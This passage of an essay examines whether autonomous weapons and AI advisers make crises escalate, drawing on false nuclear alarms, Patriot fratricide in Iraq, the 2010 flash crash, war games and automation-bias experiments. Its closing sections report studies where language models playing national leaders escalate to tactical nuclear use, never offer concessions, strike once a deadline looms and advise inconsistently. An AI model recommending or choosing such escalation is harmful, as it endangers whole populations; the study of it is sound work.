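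A false alarm in automatic mode could start the war that the system was meant to prevent. Field recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. Lowther and McGiffin would guard against such errors by requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree, and calling in a person if they did not. Suppose each of three algorithms raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 2.7 million years. But if one error in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, such as a faulty sensor or the same simulated training data, this will happen about once in 270 years. O'Brien adds that in a war the enemy would feed the sensors false data and destroy them, so errors would be most likely when the system was switched on.

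There is some evidence that automating a nuclear threat can make it more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. They told some respondents that an automated system would carry out the threat, and told the others that humans would. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and members of parliament nine points more willing to back down. But the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average, and a survey cannot show how a cabinet would behave in a real crisis.

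Whether the United States needs such a system depends on whether Russian or Chinese leaders doubt its ability to retaliate, and Lowther and McGiffin offer no direct evidence that they do. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Strategic Command had no plans for an automated launch system. The defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

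### Can a rival tell defence from attack?

In the British survey, Russia used an automated threat to protect a conquest. The same system could deter an attack on Russia itself, and another government might not know which it was for. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can arm without frightening one another if their defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Autonomous weapons often look the same in both roles. *U.S. Army Stands Up New Command to Counter China’s Area Denial Strategy* (Lariosa, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Army set up a Pacific command that will use uncrewed boats and one-way attack drones to break through defences such as China's. Taiwan wants the same types of weapon to stop an invasion.

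Limiting the range of these weapons would partly solve this problem. A mine off a Taiwanese beach threatens only ships that approach it, while a drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres could attack either an invasion fleet or a missile base on the mainland. A defender that bought mostly mines and short-range drones would therefore give its neighbours less to fear.

But short range is not always reassuring. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia by lorry and used them to attack five air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. CIMSEC's *Drones/Unmanned* puts the loss at more than a third of Russia's fleet of such bombers, which is probably too high. A Russian planner who judged the drones by their short range would have considered the bombers safe.

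## Would opposing machines escalate a crisis on their own?

A planner who misjudges a rival's drones can still correct the mistake if events move slowly enough. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms, nobody has time to do so. Their argument requires both that the exchange moves faster than the people in charge can react and that neither side can know beforehand how its software will interact with the other's. Bookselling provides a simple real example of two programs driving each other to an absurd result.

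### The $23.7 million book

In spring 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on how flies develop. Used copies on Amazon started at about $35, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the prices change and worked out the rules behind them, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and wanted to charge enough to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in.

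Each rule makes sense on its own. Together they multiplied the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach $23,698,655.93, the peak on 18 April. Someone presumably noticed, because the first seller's price dropped to $106.23 the next day.

Both prices rise whenever the product of the two sellers' factors is greater than one. If the second seller had charged 1.001 times the first seller's price, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen. Neither seller could tell which would happen by examining only its own program.

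The same arithmetic applies to shots. Suppose one state programs its swarm to answer any attack with 0.8 times the force it received. If the rival's swarm answers with 1.2 times, the product is 0.96 and the fighting dies out. If the rival's factor is 1.3, the product is 1.04 and the fighting grows, even though the first state always replies with less force than it received. Measurement errors can also make fighting grow. If two states both reply with 0.9 times the force they think they received, the fighting should die out. But if each overestimates every attack by 20 per cent, each actually replies with 1.08 times the force it received, and the fighting grows by about 17 per cent with each round of two replies.

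The bookselling case is much weaker evidence about speed. Each round took a day, so 52 rounds would have taken more than seven weeks. Either seller could have stepped in at any time, but the spiral continued because nobody was checking. Governments watch a military confrontation more closely than booksellers watch one title, so a similar spiral between weapons would probably have to be fast to get out of hand. At one round per second, 52 rounds would take less than a minute.

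### The flash crash

Trading programs reacted quickly to one another in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. At 2.32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of what followed. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They then traded many of the contracts back and forth, about 27,000 in 14 seconds according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

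The price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By then orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back, and the price rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program went on selling until 2.51, as FOW reports, so the pause stopped the fall without anyone correcting the program that started it. But the damage had spread to other markets. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

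Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When prices were already falling, their programs sold to the last buyers at each price before slower traders could. If war is similar, machine speed is more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to start one.

The comparison with war holds in that separate firms had written the programs and kept them secret, nobody had tested them together, and they acted faster than a person could follow. It fails on how the crash ended. Every order for the contract passed through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once. States have no authority above them that could do the same, and a state that paused its own swarm might lose it. The sinking of a ship, unlike a trade on an exchange, also cannot be cancelled. And a low price attracts buyers, whose purchases slow the fall, whereas losses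 in battle tend to create demands for revenge.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Armed forces have seen automated weapons fire by mistake. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

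The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, apparently without the jet's crew knowing. The battery did not have the codes for a second identification signal loaded, and some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.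 If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The officer did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. An interceptor launched, searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

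How bad this record looks depends on what one counts. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, notes that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, the system made one fatal mistake per million observations. It also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But even rare errors matter when real attacks are also rare, as with nuclear warning systems. In a crisis before a war has started, there may be no real attacks, in which case any shot the system fired would be a mistake.

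The incidents are good evidence for the first step in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, the mistaken shot, but no evidence for the later steps, because no opposing machine fired back. The Defense Science Board records a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one, but both belonged to the same coalition. Britain and the United States shared their evidence about the Tornado openly. If the jet had belonged to a rival, its government would have had to decide whether the attack was deliberate without seeing the battery's records.

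### Two kinds of opacity

The officer at battalion headquarters did not foresee how the Patriot system would respond to an order, which is an example of opacity to operators. Opacity to rivals arises when a government loses an aircraft and can't tell whether someone ordered the shot, the weapon malfunctioned, or the weapon's software had learned a response that nobody chose. Either kind can exist without the other. For example, a navy may know that its own missile misfired but have no way to prove it to a rival.

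Patriot followed fixed rules, but Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, expects machine-learning software to be less predictable, and compares it to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When AlphaGo's developers published games it had played against itself, experts found the strategies utterly foreign. A weapon trained in a similar way might adopt a strategy of shooting first that its commanders never imagined. Leys doubts that experience will solve the problem, because a more adaptable weapon would easily beat a perfectly predictable one, and lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their replacements.

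This argument goes too far in one respect, because a weapon that moves unpredictably can still fire predictably. Engineers could let a drone learn to dodge while a short, fixed rule governs when it may open fire. The rule would still depend on the drone's sensors, so it would not have saved the Tornado, but it would prevent the drone from learning to fire first.

Threats are weaker when a government can't predict what its own weapons will do, or when its rival can't tell why they acted as they did. Schelling observed that a threat works only when the rival believes that it will suffer if it crosses the line and be safe if it doesn't. A government that can't predict its own weapons can't honestly promise that safety. Even a government with perfect control may fail to get its message across, because a deliberate warning shot can look like a malfunction. Restraint is even harder to signal. If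 a drone holds its fire on orders, the rival may conclude that the drone never detected the target.

Opacity to rivals can also be useful because it makes excuses more believable. Suppose a government thinks that in a tense week there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival will order a limited attack and a 1 per cent chance that one of the rival's weapons will fire by mistake. If a shot comes, the two explanations are equally likely. With a more reliable weapon that has only a 0.1 per cent chance of misfiring, the probability that the shot was deliberate is 91 per cent, so the shot is a much clearer warning. Now suppose the rival says it was an accident, and that a deliberate attacker would tell this lie half the time. For the unreliable weapon, the probability of a deliberate attack falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The excuse makes little difference for the reliable weapon, where the probability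 falls only from 91 to 83 per cent.

### Five imaginary crises

Leys uses five invented crises to explore how autonomous weapons might affect bargaining between states. They are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a disputed shot could either escalate a crisis or calm it.

In one scenario, a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish jet with several politicians aboard. Russia says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey, a NATO member, demands American military action. The United States would rather not fight Russia, and the possible malfunction gives it a reason to propose inspections instead. As Leys puts it, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Leaders might still hold Russia responsible for its own weapon and retaliate to keep their threats credible.

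In another scenario, an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the records that might have explained it. Each government accuses the other, and a war begins. Outsiders know as little about the cause as they did in the Turkish case. The main difference is that Washington wanted to believe Russia's excuse, while two rivals that have been through a period of tension are ready to believe the worst of each other.

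In a third, milder crisis, an American fighter with four autonomous escorts flies through airspace that China claims over disputed islands. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort classifies it as a danger to the fighter and rams the drone, which is too close to shoot. Nobody dies, so neither government is under much pressure to retaliate, but both send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less dangerous. The total risk of war could therefore rise or fall. For example, if each encounter were half as likely to lead to war but there were three times as many encounters, the risk would rise by half.

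The Korean crisis starts with a proposal in Congress to replace American soldiers on the border with robot sentries. The soldiers protect South Korea partly because their deaths would almost force the United States to fight, and the loss of robots would not. Washington could restore the threat of retaliation by programming weapons to strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border, and to cut off contact with American commanders at that moment. The threat would be highly credible, but a software fault or a large military exercise could start a war that nobody could call off. The remaining crisis has no opposing machines. It involves stealthy autonomous aircraft that let a president threaten a dictator without risking pilots.

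The war with China also illustrates the problem Haas raised of weapons that can't be recalled. Early in the fighting, the United States orders autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Both sides then destroy each other's communications satellites. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but news of it doesn't reach one of the submarines, which sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit they can't recall the rest, and China breaks off the talks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) similarly warned that handing combat to machines could make wars harder to end as well as to limit.

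### RAND's war game

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game on similar questions for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan has described the game move by move.

The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched. Its AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, and the Americans could not see the point of it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.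 The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the islands. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and by the end the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves gives more support to the argument about opacity than to the one about speed. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes much of the escalation to American confusion about what China's AI was doing, and to a belief that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. These misjudgements developed over a blockade and a submarine campaign, not over seconds. The autonomous missile defences, the fastest weapons in the exercise near the islands, provoked no response.

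In the game, the risk of escalation seemed lowest when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as was mostly true of the allies. It seemed highest when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the allies' caution left China to choose when to escalate. Players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve, a signal that a real rival might not be able to see. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. It also found that replacing crewed weapons with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally, which gives some reason to doubt Leys's Korean example.

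This was a single exploratory game. It cannot show how far the crisis would have escalated without autonomous weapons, and it relied on people to imagine how the machines would behave. League and Dawson (2026), who ran a war game between AI players, note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that organisers of war games generally play few rounds, leave many variables uncontrolled and tend to favour action. Two years before RAND's report, Leys had proposed a better design, in which players go through the same crisis with and without autonomous weapons.

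### Distance, time limits and pauses

The most common reply to the fear that machines could start a war too quickly for people to stop it is that weapons still have to travel. Suppose two groups of ships and drones destroy each other in two minutes, and the nearest other forces are 300 kilometres away. Jets flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take 20 minutes to arrive, and ships travelling at 55 kilometres an hour would take more than five hours. Governments could use that time to telephone each other. Supplies also limit the losses, since a swarm of 100 drones can lose at most 100 drones, whereas two pricing programs can keep raising a price for as long as they run. So even if nobody could stop the skirmish, people would usually have time to decide whether it became a war.

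Distance gives less protection against some weapons. It doesn't delay a cyberattack, and a missile at six times the speed of sound covers 300 kilometres in under three minutes. Rivals also tend to move their forces closer together in a crisis. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation distinguishes systems that have to act at machine speed, such as cyber and missile defences, from slower ones, such as loitering munitions, whose attacks a person has time to approve. It expects the slower ones to be the most common. That is reassuring, but people don't always intervene when they have time. Patriot is a missile defence system, and its operators had time to stop it from firing at the Tornado but didn't.

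Commanders can also limit where and for how long a weapon operates. If the submarines in Leys's war had disarmed themselves after seven days without new orders, they would have been harmless by the time of the ceasefire. But an enemy who knew about the time limit could disarm them by blocking their communications for a week, so a navy might refuse to set one. A limit on area has a similar weakness, because an enemy who discovers the boundary can wait outside it. Still, it would keep an armed drone away from another country's border, where a mistaken shot would do the most political damage.

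A pause is harder to arrange between rivals than on a financial exchange. If one swarm stops for five seconds while the other destroys ten drones a second, the first loses 50 drones. A state would accept that only if it thought the first shot was probably a mistake, or if the drones were cheap. It could more easily limit the size of its replies. As with the book price, the multipliers matter: if a swarm always answers with half the force it received, the fighting will die down unless the rival answers with more than double. The state would lose some local fights this way. It might accept the loss of a few drones, but not of a ship with 300 sailors aboard.

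The loss of the F/A-18 showed that the people who operate a pause also have to understand it. After that incident the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission before intercepting a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so the decision did no harm.

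## Do people prevent escalation better than machines?

People were in charge of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, yet most arguments for human control assume that a person is a safeguard. Altmann and Sauer assume this when they contrast swarms with the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War, which people had at least a few minutes to check. Those alarms are the best-known evidence that people can stop a war that machines seem to be starting, but the strength of that evidence depends on why people doubted the machines.

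### False alarms in the American warning system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, although he was not aboard. Six minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellites had not confirmed any launches, and American leaders decided not to retaliate.

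Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls it a distortion to say, as accounts usually do, that a technician had loaded a training tape into the live system by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

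Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, gave this account to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski knew the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to check that the American bombers were taking off, and waited for confirmation. Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but others dispute the date. Odom had received a call at four in the morning on 3 October about a missile that a submarine off Oregon had supposedly fired. In *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Archive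 reports that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Brzezinski believed the alarm. According to Gates, he was convinced the United States had to hit back and didn't wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. His contribution was to wait for a second report, and data from other machines then showed that the alarm was false.

The alarms of June 1980 ended in the same way. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. A faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but the radars and satellites showed nothing unusual and commanders went no further. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter that other faults might cause more false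 alarms, but added that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step.

In all these cases people checked one system against others that worked independently, which a simple program could also have done. The alarms are therefore good evidence that it helps to have several kinds of sensor and enough time to consult them, but weaker evidence that people have an ability machines lack.

People's precautions also carried a risk. Journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American bombers preparing to take off and responded in kind. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

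### Petrov's five minutes

Stanislav Petrov's decision owed more to his own judgement. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that received data from a new satellite warning system. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very tense. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and the computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning to his superiors. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction instead, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). He could not be sure he was right until the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later according to the National Security Archive. Sunlight reflected by clouds had triggered the false alarm.

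The broadcaster RFE/RL lists three reasons for his decision: ground radars had not confirmed the launches, he did not entirely trust such a new system, and he thought it odd that the United States would attack with only five missiles. The first is the same cross-check that ended the American alarms. The other two drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A programmer could have written a rule to treat a small attack as suspicious, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

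Petrov's reasoning was sensible but not certain, since an enemy might have fired a few missiles at Soviet command centres before a larger attack. He also said that his decision was more gut feeling than logic, and that he had told himself he would not be the cause of a third world war. This reluctance is a different safeguard from good judgement, because it would have applied equally to a real attack. Nuclear commanders want officers who hesitate over false alarms but not over real attacks, and nobody knows whether Petrov would have hesitated over a real one.

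Petrov also did not control any missiles. His superiors might have recognized the alarm as false themselves, so the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong.

### Why alarms that ended well prove little

These accounts, together with a minor false alarm on 28 May 1980, give six alarms between 1979 and 1983, all of which people handled without disaster. Six alarms are too few to rule out an average failure rate of one in ten. If the people on duty had a 90 per cent chance of handling each alarm correctly, they would have a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of handling all six correctly.

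More alarms would not solve the problem, because a failure might have left nobody to record it. Imagine 100 worlds that each go through six alarms, and suppose that any mistake starts a nuclear war that leaves no historians alive. Historians survive in about 53 worlds if officers are right 90 per cent of the time, but in only one or two if officers are right half the time. In both cases, every surviving historian finds a perfect record. Real mistakes would not always have led to war, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, raises the same problem of "survivorship bias" in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). He suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because scholars can study only crises that ended without nuclear use.

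The alarms also occurred under different conditions. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a serious confrontation. Even a reliable estimate of how officers performed in those years would therefore be weak evidence of how they would perform during a crisis.

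### The USS *Vincennes*

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an automated system that tracks aircraft and can direct missiles against them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Some reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

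The *Vincennes* crew distrusted a system that was right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the opposite problem, automation bias, and trusted a system that was wrong. Petrov also distrusted his system, and people remember him as a hero because it happened to be wrong. A willingness to overrule machines therefore helps only if people can tell when the machine is mistaken.

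### How people respond to a machine's advice

Experiments can measure this ability better than a handful of famous incidents can. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest, a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with partly hidden aircraft and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

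People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The rate of switching after AI advice also varied with skill, from more than 25 per cent for people who got every practice round wrong to 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

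But participants could switch without being biased. On average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, skill and other differences, the estimated rates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch if told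 that the AI had been thoroughly tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

These results suggest that training can reduce automation bias by about half. They don't prove it, because West Point selects its students and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, there would be about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis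 covers 516, or nearly all of them.

The experiments probably understate automation bias in one respect. Their AI adviser was wrong about half the time, while armed forces would use a system only if it was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. An operator who has seen a system succeed 500 times has little reason to look closely at its next proposal. In Horowitz's account, people gradually learn from experience how far to rely on a machine, but that experience can also lead them to stop checking its work.

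Advice from AI can discourage the use of force. In two survey experiments reported in *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022), American national security experts were less willing to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Distrust of AI might give a government more time to decide in a crisis, but it could also lead the government to ignore a correct warning.

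In the other experiment, experts thought that an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. This counts against Leys's hope that a government could use a possible malfunction as a reason not to fight. A malfunction leaves no individual officer to blame, but the experts seem to have blamed the country that deployed the weapon.

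### Approving and vetoing

The aircraft experiments made independent judgment easier than many real arrangements do. Participants decided for themselves before they saw any advice, so they had their own answer to defend. An operator who only approves attacks, such as an officer reviewing a list of targets drawn up by software, usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent view. Armed forces could copy the experiments by asking operators to classify a target before they see the software's answer. This would take longer, but it would show whether the operator was judging the target or just agreeing with the software.

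An operator who can only veto has a harder task, because the weapon fires unless they notice a mistake in time. The experiments didn't test this, since nobody had to spot an error unprompted.

**An illustration of the veto.** Suppose a group of weapons makes ten attacks a second, and a person needs two seconds to recognise that something is wrong and press the stop button. Then

10 attacks per second × 2 seconds = 20 attacks

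happen before the veto takes effect. Two seconds is optimistic. If the operator needs 20 seconds to work out whether the targets are hostile, 200 attacks happen first, and a swarm of 100 single-use drones would have finished after ten seconds. A slower weapon makes the veto useful again. At one attack every five seconds, an operator who reacts in two seconds can stop everything after the first attack.

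Whether a person improves the result also depends on which mistakes matter. Suppose that software proposes 100 attacks, 90 correct and 10 mistaken, and that the operator has time to consider each one. The operator stops 8 of the mistaken attacks but also wrongly blocks 9 of the correct ones. That leaves 11 errors, one more than the software would have made alone, but only 2 of them are mistaken attacks. In a confrontation that has not yet become a war, a mistaken attack is much more dangerous than a failure to attack, so the operator is worth having. But on a ship under missile attack, any of the 9 blocked shots could lead to the crew's deaths.

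### Language models in simulated crises

Even if people are imperfect safeguards, machines may be worse. Since 2024, researchers have tested how AI behaves in a crisis by having large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders or advisers.

In the first well-known study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models'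 choices.

In Payne's far more elaborate simulation, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

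At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Claude reached it in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures may overstate actual strikes, because Payne ranks a threat of all-out attack above tactical use, and a side that went straight to such a threat would also count. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a slightly lower choice to the top of the scale.

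Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18 per cent of those at or above tactical use. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight available concessions in any game. Human leaders sometimes make concessions, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis, which ended after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba and Kennedy privately promised to remove American ones from Turkey.

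Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without one, it was cautious, reached tactical nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of them. In one game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, but on the last turn before the deadline it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the strikes into all-out war. A safety test without a deadline would have made this model look peaceful. The accident also shows that escalating to just short of all-out war is dangerous, because a small error is then enough to start one.

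The rules of Payne's game explain part of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game, so a model playing to win had a strong reason to escalate. Payne's game had no human players, so it's unclear how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

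Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a simpler method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied the country each model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

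GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. Part of it arises because Payne's figures count games rather than single decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at some point in 28 per cent of such games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still well below GPT-5.2's 64 per cent. The reward for escalation and the build-up of hostility from turn to turn probably account for much of the rest.

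For anyone who wants advice from a language model, the most worrying result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers to an identical question about escalation agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and not in others. The advice also varied by country. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

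In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), some of the nine models tested recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The models chose the last move in a scripted crisis between two invented countries. Only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game.

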